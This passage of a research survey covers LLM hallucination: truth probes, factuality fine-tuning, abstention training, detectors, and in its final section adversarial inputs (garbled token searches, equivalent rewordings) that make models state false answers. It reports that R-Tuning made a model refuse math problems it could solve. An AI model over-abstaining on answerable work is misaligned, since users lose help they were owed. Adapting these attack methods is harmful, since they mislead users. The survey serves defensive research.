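Steering may still work where a probe fails. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering largely restored traits such as honesty under malicious system prompts. It also reports that an honesty direction from a trusted version of a model remained usable after further fine-tuning. An earlier study found that steering elicits honesty only weakly, which the 2026 paper attributes largely to the data and layer used to compute the direction.

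### Negation, counting and wording

Probes can also fail without any instruction to deceive. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes classified almost all the plain statements correctly but got almost all the negated ones wrong. A probe that checked whether the city and country match and ignored "not" would make this error. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

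The directions also depend on the wording around a statement. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it.

Transfer was worse when the model had to work something out. One task gave a list of five cities and stated how many were in a particular country. A probe trained on this task reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The four models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

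### One truth direction or many

Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that models have a separate representation of truth for each kind of task. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites further evidence for this view, including findings that paraphrases and typos disrupt some probes. But it also cites work in which training on varied datasets improved transfer.

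Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific directions coexist. They used five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data at once worked on all of it, including the sycophantic lies. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't prove that they share no direction. After removing the general directions from the activations, the researchers still found others that worked for a single kind of statement and were near chance on the rest.

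The general direction was less useful for steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one on SimpleQA Verified. The specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general one lowered them by about 7%. Both effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so the specific directions did little to correct mistakes.

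## Training for factual answers and abstention

Unlike steering, training changes a model's weights. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Both steps can increase hallucination if they teach the model to answer questions beyond its knowledge.

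### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which questions the model could already answer, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 170 answers to each question, ten by greedy decoding and the rest by sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

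They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained the model for up to 50 passes through the data. The test questions were about other facts, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it knew.

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model learned them. A linear formula fits the results fairly well:

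accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the corresponding share for unknown examples. The harm also spread to types of question not in the training set, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

The table shows accuracy after training on a single kind of fact, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes.

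| Model's answers before training | All test questions | Questions it had always got right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right with greedy decoding | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Sometimes right with greedy decoding | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Right only when sampled | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After long training only on facts that were new to it, the model gave wrong answers about almost half of the facts it had previously recalled most reliably. The best training examples were facts it had recalled unreliably. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or by removing facts that are new to the model from the data. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta aligned its fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had already learned.

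### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which lost about 15 percentage points on known facts. They then taught a model about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes.

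Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points when the new facts used realistic names, and by no more than 4 when they used codes. A habit of answering or a lack of storage space should have done similar harm in both cases. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may place Milan there too. When the researchers made the names partly random, the loss shrank along with the similarity.

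This doesn't entirely rule out a habit of answering, because the invented facts were all about which country a place is in, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found harm across different types of question.

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation. They train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then penalise the model for drifting from the copy's predictions while it learns the new facts. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. If the model only needs to learn a format, developers can update just its attention layers. In the main test, that kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, compared with 78% for ordinary training, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, where self-distillation cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7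 and the attention-only method cut it to 0.9.

### Preference training on scored claims

Another approach uses the model's own answers as training data. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this without human labels:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
2. Split each answer into claims and score them. One version checks the claims against Wikipedia. The other turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a model, and uses the share that agree with each other.
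3. Compare every pair of answers and mark the one with the higher average score as better. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.
4. Train the model on the pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p_b / r_b) − log(p_w / r_w)])

Here p_b and p_w are the probabilities that the model gives to the better and worse answers, r_b and r_w are the probabilities it gave before this training, σ is the sigmoid function, and β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. At the start, p_b/r_b and p_w/r_w are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the model doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41.

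The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These results are dated, but they can be compared directly with those from steering and decoding methods published the same year.

| Method | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
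| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Preference training, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Preference training, own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training a model on scores from checking its claims against Wikipedia reduced the number of wrong claims and increased the number of right ones. Scoring claims by the model's own confidence requires no reference text, but it can reinforce confident errors. For example, if a model is asked for Australia's capital 20 times and answers Sydney 18 times, that wrong claim scores 90%.

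The Wikipedia version used the same kind of automatic scoring for training and testing, so the model could have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To check, Tian and colleagues had people count errors in answers from the older Llama 1. Human-rated accuracy rose by 26 points for biographies, about the same as the automatic score, and by 18 points for medical answers, compared with 27 for the automatic score. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the automatic score seems to have overstated it for medical answers. The tests covered new people and illnesses but used the same two tasks as training, so they don't show that the model became more factual in general. The trained models wrote in a plainer, less conversational style.

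### When better examples make a worse model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that more accurate training examples can produce a less accurate model. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. On average, 55% of the claims were right with documents and 39% without. But after fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents, the model got 36% right, compared with 38% after fine-tuning on those written without. Preference training that favored the biographies written with documents over the others lowered accuracy to 24%. This is probably because the documents contained facts the model did not know, the problem Gekhman and colleagues had studied.

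FLAME first classifies each instruction by whether it needs a factual answer. For instructions that do, the model trains on its own answers instead of human ones. The preference step then combines pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness with pairs ranked for factuality. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 42% under standard training to 48%. On general instructions, another model rated its answers above the standard model's 51% of the time, so helpfulness did not suffer.

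Training on only the factuality pairs after standard fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims in biographies to 47%, but the judge preferred the model's answers only 41% of the time, and its answers to factual prompts were 22% to 28% shorter than those of the model trained only for helpfulness. Training only for helpfulness made answers longer and added false claims. Even with the full FLAME method, the model made slightly more false claims than correct ones in biographies.

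### Faithful Finetuning

Faithful Finetuning (Hu et al., 2024) trains Llama 2 7B to write a fact relevant to the question, then answer using both the question and the fact. The training data, from HaluEval, pairs each question with an answer and a supporting fact. Training gives slightly more weight to names and other important words in the fact, and changes only the ten parts of the network most closely associated with hallucination.

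Used alone, the method left the MC1 score on TruthfulQA almost unchanged (24.6% before, 24.5% after) and raised accuracy on the two parts of FACTOR by 2 to 3 points. The gain was larger in combination with TruthX, which edits activations. MC2 rose from 70.9% with TruthX alone to 74.0% with both. However, the researchers reported the training checkpoint with the highest MC2 score, so they selected the model on the same test they used to evaluate it. On the news part of FACTOR, the combination scored 65.4%, below the 72.2% of the original Llama 2.

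### Learning to say "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) trained models to abstain when they lacked the answer. In this method, developers first find the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to answer those with a phrase such as "I don't know", according to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025).

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same idea on a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. At the best stopping point, the ordinary model answered 43% of the test questions correctly and 57% wrongly. When they labelled the unknown facts "I don't know", the figures imply that the model answered 36% correctly and 22% wrongly, and abstained on 41%. It gave about 35 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 fewer right ones.

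Zhang and colleagues reported that the ability to abstain carried over to other tasks, but this transfer can make a model refuse questions it could answer before training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, applied a version of R-Tuning to a Llama model using CRAG, a set of factual questions, and then tested it on school mathematics. It abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, although the original model had solved 83%. Fine-tuning on plain answers also cut the score, to 16%, so the training format probably caused much of the drop, but the model trained that way still attempted the problems.

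### How three rewards set a threshold

TruthRL replaces the fixed labels with reinforcement learning. The model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns a reward a instead of zero, the earlier rule for when to answer, based on the chance c of being right and the penalty k for a wrong answer, becomes:

c > (a + k) / (1 + k)

With TruthRL's rewards, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right birth year for a minor chemist. Its expected reward for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining, so it should answer. If abstaining earned 0.5, the threshold would rise to 75% and the model should abstain.

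The model can learn this without calculating it. For each question, it writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average reward is 0.25. The abstention's reward of 0 is below that, so abstaining becomes less likely. With one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.25, so abstaining becomes more likely. Giving abstentions and wrong answers the same reward would favour guessing, as most benchmarks do.

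Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three different rewards for abstaining and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last three columns are percentages of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers but also 6.1 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a right one does good. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with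 a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

The next table gives averages for the same Llama model over four sets of questions, again with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
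| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Compared with training on a reward that only scores answers as right or wrong, TruthRL produced about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Without documents, it cut the original model's wrong answers from 53% to 21%, while right answers fell by about one percentage point.

The training questions all came from CRAG, so the other three sets tested whether the behaviour would transfer. It mostly did, and TruthRL also did slightly better than the original model in school mathematics. On MuSiQue, however, it answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher. The error rate on CRAG was between 18% and 20% with each of three judge models, so TruthRL is unlikely to have merely learned to produce answers that one judge favours.

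### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that these models hallucinate more, but notes a dispute about whether this applies to models that have completed the whole training process. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models hallucinate substantially more in long answers, according to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026).

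The choice of reward may explain much of the disagreement. In the TruthRL experiments, the same model and training method gave 48% wrong answers with one reward and 19% with another. In OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, mainly because it abstained far more often.

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce false reasoning, as *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) points out. Asked which hemisphere Australia's capital is in, a model could reason that the capital is Sydney and still correctly answer "southern". Training would then make the false step more likely. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes FSPO, which rewards factual accuracy at each step, but notes that most such methods need external knowledge to detect errors.

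More reasoning when answering seems to make little difference to hallucination rates overall. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on synthetic worlds whose facts are fully known. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning turned off and at its highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about causes.

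For long answers, Chen and colleagues combined rewards for accuracy, detail and relevance, so that a model could not earn a high reward just by writing very little.

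## Checking answers after they are written

Even a well-trained model gives some false answers, so developers can add a check that runs before the user sees each answer. Some checks need no reference text. The software runs the same question through the model several times and measures how much the answers disagree.

### Comparing several answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a passage by comparing it with other samples from the same model. Manakul, Liusie and Gales reasoned that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary from sample to sample. They used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then sampled 20 more passages on each subject. In the most accurate version of the method, a language model classifies whether each sample supports each sentence of the original passage. A sample counts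 as 0 if it supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 samples don't support a date of birth, the sentence scores 0.75.

Annotators found errors in 73% of GPT-3's sentences. The method's scores for whole passages correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples, since the correlation was still 0.76 with only four.

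### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper published in *Nature*, measured disagreement between meanings instead of wordings:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a language model judges this.
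3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c), summed over the groups c

Here P(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. If token probabilities are available, the software can use them instead of counting answers.

In the opening example, the model gave Canberra a probability of 72% and Sydney 27%, so ten sampled answers might well include seven for Canberra and three for Sydney. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" go into one group. The two groups' shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61.

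| Ten sampled answers | Group shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Canberra, three Sydney | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Ten Canberra | 1 | 0 |
| Ten Sydney | 1 | 0 |

Without the grouping step, ten different phrasings of "Canberra" would score ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, where guessing would score 0.5. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687.

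Grouping can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged them. An attacker may be able to change the score by rewording the question.

### When the model repeats a falsehood

Semantic entropy measures whether sampled answers agree, not whether they are true. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, ten answers of Sydney have the same semantic entropy as ten of Canberra. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 95%, all ten samples will name Sydney about 60% of the time, and the check will not flag the error.

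Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and not for errors that a model has learned consistently. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for confident errors that persist under every rephrasing.)

Popular myths can even make a disagreement check perform worse than guessing. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, including one that measures how much a model's internal states vary across ten samples. That detector's AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, while guessing would score 0.5. The paper explains that the model's states varied little when it was confident in a myth.

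In a long answer, one error can make later ones harder to detect. A model that has written that Sydney is Australia's capital may confidently add that parliament meets there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. There were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Larger models generally made fewer unsupported claims overall, despite the paper's title, but making one raised their risk of making another by more than it did in smaller models.

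### From a flag to a correction

A system that detects a likely error still needs a way to find the right answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers (80) and 20% of the right ones (180). Withholding every flagged answer cuts the error rate among the rest from 10% to under 3%, but the user loses 180 correct answers. At the same detection rates, a more accurate model would have a larger share of correct answers among those flagged. To keep those answers, the system needs a second step that identifies which flagged answers are wrong and replaces only those.

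Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced, combines detection and correction:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton, but when asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago. In a similar test, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

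The checks worked better when the model answered them without seeing its draft, because it otherwise tended to repeat what it had written. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones, since models tended to agree with whatever claim the question contained. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" is a better check than "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

The table shows results for Llama 65B, using the best version of the method for each task. The biography figures are estimates based on the average number of facts and the share that were correct.

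| Task | Right items per answer | Wrong items per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Biographies | about 9.3 → 8.8 | about 7.3 → 3.5 |

Much of the improvement came from deleting claims, and the lists lost about a third of their correct names. But on closed-book questions with several answers, the model's recall of correct answers rose from 38% to 46%, so some of its revisions must have added correct information.

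### Evidence and debate

A system can also answer the checking questions from documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer from retrieved documents, turns each claim into a question, and answers that question from the same documents. If its confidence in the answer to a question is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again. The final answer flags any claims the system could not verify. Checking against documents can correct a false claim that the model repeats every time, if the documents are accurate.

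In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own. In *LM vs LM*, a related method from 2023, one model repeatedly questions another to find inconsistencies. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that such inconsistencies can reveal wrong answers better than confidence scores do. But models trained on similar web pages may share a misconception, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

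### The cost in model calls

These estimates show the extra work for one answer. The last four rows assume a long answer with ten claims to check.

| Check | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, short answer | 10 samples and up to 90 brief comparisons of meaning (45 pairs, each checked in both directions) |
| SelfCheckGPT, eight-sentence passage | 20 samples and 160 comparisons |
| Chain-of-Verification | 12 calls, or 22 with a separate comparison of each fact with the draft |
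| Search-based checking, as in SAFE | about 60 calls and 50 searches |
| Debate between three models, with two rounds of revision | 8 calls |
| Classifier that reads internal states | no extra calls |

A small entailment model can make the comparisons with less computation, and many of the calls can run in parallel. But repeating this work for every answer still takes a lot of computation, which is one reason researchers have looked for detectors that need only a single answer.

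### Reading the model's internal states

The truth probes that researchers use for steering can also serve as detectors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such probe, SAPLMA (2023), with 15 other detectors. The table gives AUC in percent, averaged over eight sets of questions. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model's own predictions, and self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. The two sampling methods used five extra answers.

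| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 66.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with an entailment model | 69.8 | 73.7 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity | 71.2 | 76.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-evaluation | 68.5 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| SAPLMA | 76.0 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Semantic entropy did much worse than in the *Nature* paper, perhaps because this test used half as many samples and included multiple-choice and reading questions. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, beat it on all four models. SAPLMA did best of the five, but it was trained on labelled examples from each dataset it was tested on.

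Probes can also flag errors while the model is still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. On Llama-3.3-70B's long answers, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87 and one that also adjusted the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A Claude model with web search produced the training labels. It agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 examples, so the probes probably learned some of its mistakes.

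High scores can also come from the way researchers built a dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUC of 0.91 for SAPLMA on HaluBench, but a control that only compared the wording of answers scored 0.77 there. Most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, where an answer's length can give away whether it is correct. Another probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

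### Do the detectors work on new questions?

A probe may learn to recognise a type of task instead of an error. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found an example in RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when writing text from structured data, but in about half on the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every answer to the structured-data task had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70. When the researchers trained a simple probe on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

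Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove the information specific to a subject. Their method, QAOD, subtracts the part of the answer's internal representation that points in the same direction as the question's:

v = a − [(a · q) / (q · q)] q

Here a and q are lists of numbers that represent the answer and the question. The detector uses only the remainder, v. The researchers trained it on general questions and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table compares its AUC, in percent, with those of SAPLMA and SINdex. SINdex is related to semantic entropy and needs ten samples but no training.

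| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | QAOD, trained on general questions | SINdex, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.7 | 59.2 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2 | 56.8 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.7 | 55.3 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 81.4 |

QAOD recovered most of the accuracy that SAPLMA lost on the unfamiliar subject, using less than 2% of the computation needed to generate an answer. SINdex still did slightly better on every model, so repeated sampling may be worth the extra computation when a developer has no labelled examples from the subject. These results come from only one new dataset.

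Smaller changes between training and testing affect probes less. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes' performance fell by less than 5% when they were tested with a different style of prompt. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but training on short answers wasn't enough for long ones.

### When separate evidence or another model helps

A model that checks its own work may repeat the mistake it is supposed to find. If it firmly associates Australia's capital with Sydney, it may give that answer in the draft, in every sample and in reply to its own checking question. Chain-of-Verification helps when the model knows the fact but failed to use it in the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own knowledge limits the gain. In their biography test, the method scored higher overall than Perplexity AI, which searched for evidence,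 but Perplexity AI did better on very rare facts.

Manakul and colleagues tested the value of outside evidence by replacing GPT-3's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when a language model made the comparison, but fell from 0.65 to 0.29 with simple word counts, because one paragraph contains too few words for that method. In Kim and colleagues' re-test, outside evidence also helped more with persistent errors than the other methods did.

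How much a second model helps in checking answers depends on how it is used. With four samples, ChatGPT was slightly better than GPT-3 at judging whether the samples supported GPT-3's sentences (a correlation of 0.76 against 0.73). But when Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA 30B's token probabilities to assess GPT-3's text, the best correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities. A model can assign a low probability to another model's true sentence because it is written in a different style.

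A classifier trained on the second model's internal states (a probe) may avoid this problem. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions for probes trained on another dataset, though the difference in answer length may explain some of this performance. The probes transferred less well to dialogue and summaries.

Chakrabarti compared a model's predictions with those of a stronger model while the first was still writing. Where the predictions diverged sharply, the software made the first model less likely to choose tokens on which the disagreement was unusually large or small. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The result is good evidence that a stronger model can reveal errors that the first model's own uncertainty does not. However, a developer who can run the stronger model at every step could also have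 it write the answer.

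## Inputs designed to induce hallucination

Most of the tests so far used ordinary questions and counted the errors. An adversary instead tries to make the model fail by changing the question's wording, the claims inside it, the supplied documents or the instructions. If the change alters the correct answer, a different answer is not an error, so the constraints on an attack matter as much as its success rate.

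### Nonsense and garbled questions

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) tested whether meaningless text could make a model state a falsehood chosen in advance. They collected common-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly, then made each answer false by swapping one element, such as the winner of the 2020 US presidential election. They then used software to search for an input that made the false answer as probable as possible. One version of the search could change only a few tokens of the question, while the other started from random tokens and could produce meaningless text.

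The table shows how often people judged that the model had given the planned false answer.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A few tokens changed | 92% | 54% |
| Random tokens | 81% | 31% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 26 questions, so they are rough. When the random input grew from 10 tokens to 30, the rate for Llama 2 rose from 23% to 65%, probably because the search could change more positions.

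Limiting the number of changed tokens doesn't guarantee that the search preserves a question's meaning. Some of the garbled questions contained a hint of the planned answer. Vicuna named Barry Diller as the founder of Apple after the search inserted "Barry" into the question, and gave London as the capital of France after the search inserted "UK". The search also changed a question about when the Second World War started into one about where it started.

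Yao and colleagues also found a partial defence. The model was usually less certain of the first token of its answer when the input was adversarial. Rejecting inputs when this uncertainty exceeded a threshold blocked 46% of the random inputs and 62% of the garbled ones, without blocking any ordinary questions.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues object that such attacks reveal little about real use, because people don't type nonsense. They also exclude attacks that change the question, since a new question may need a new answer. The aim is to find the most harmful rewording among those with the same meaning:

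maximise H(q′), subject to q ⇔ q′

Here q is the original question and q′ the reworded one. The symbol ⇔ means that each question implies the other, so they have the same right answer. H measures how strongly the rewording pushes the model towards an error. In SECA, H is the log probability of a chosen wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

The test used 347 questions from MMLU on which every target model gave the right option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave a false or unfaithful explanation. The researchers allowed 30 tries per question and counted the question as a success if any try worked. The table includes the same measure for the original questions, with no rewording.

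| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 37% |

The original questions produced at least one error so often because a small chance of error on each try can become a large chance over 30 tries. If each try has an independent probability p of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰. A rate of 48% over 30 tries corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per try, and 80% to about 5%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so these per-try rates are only illustrations, but they show why the 80% figure doesn't mean that the model usually gets a reworded question wrong.

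SECA's rewordings tended to be longer and to use a wider vocabulary than the originals. They had less effect in several subjects that mainly test recall, such as law and philosophy, than in those that require reasoning. The results are therefore weaker evidence about simple factual questions, such as naming a capital city.

The paper reports no changes of meaning in the final rewordings, but the language model that checked them had also filtered them during the search. In a separate comparison, two human annotators judged that 23% to 32% of the pairs this model accepted as equivalent were not equivalent. Some successful attacks may therefore have changed the meaning of the question.

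*The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) used subtle changes of language against models protected by methods meant to improve factuality.

### Rewording a question about a document

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026), Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio apply the same constraint to questions about a supplied document. The attacker changes only the question, so failures can't be due to bad search results. H now measures how poorly the document supports the answer, and the attack success rate is the share of originally faithful answers that become unfaithful after an equivalent rewording of the question.

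The researchers tested five commercial models without access to their internal calculations. FaithEval here refers only to the subset with deliberately false documents. FailSafeQA uses long company filings, and ANAH-v2 uses shorter passages on general subjects. The table gives percentages for an adapted version of SECA.

| Model | FaithEval: faithful answers | FaithEval: attack success | FailSafeQA: attack success | ANAH-v2: attack success |
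|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86 → 48 | 47 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84 → 42 | 52 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72 → 22 | 70 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-5-chat | 92 → 38 | 57 | 16 | 10 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82 → 36 | 57 | 51 | 40 |

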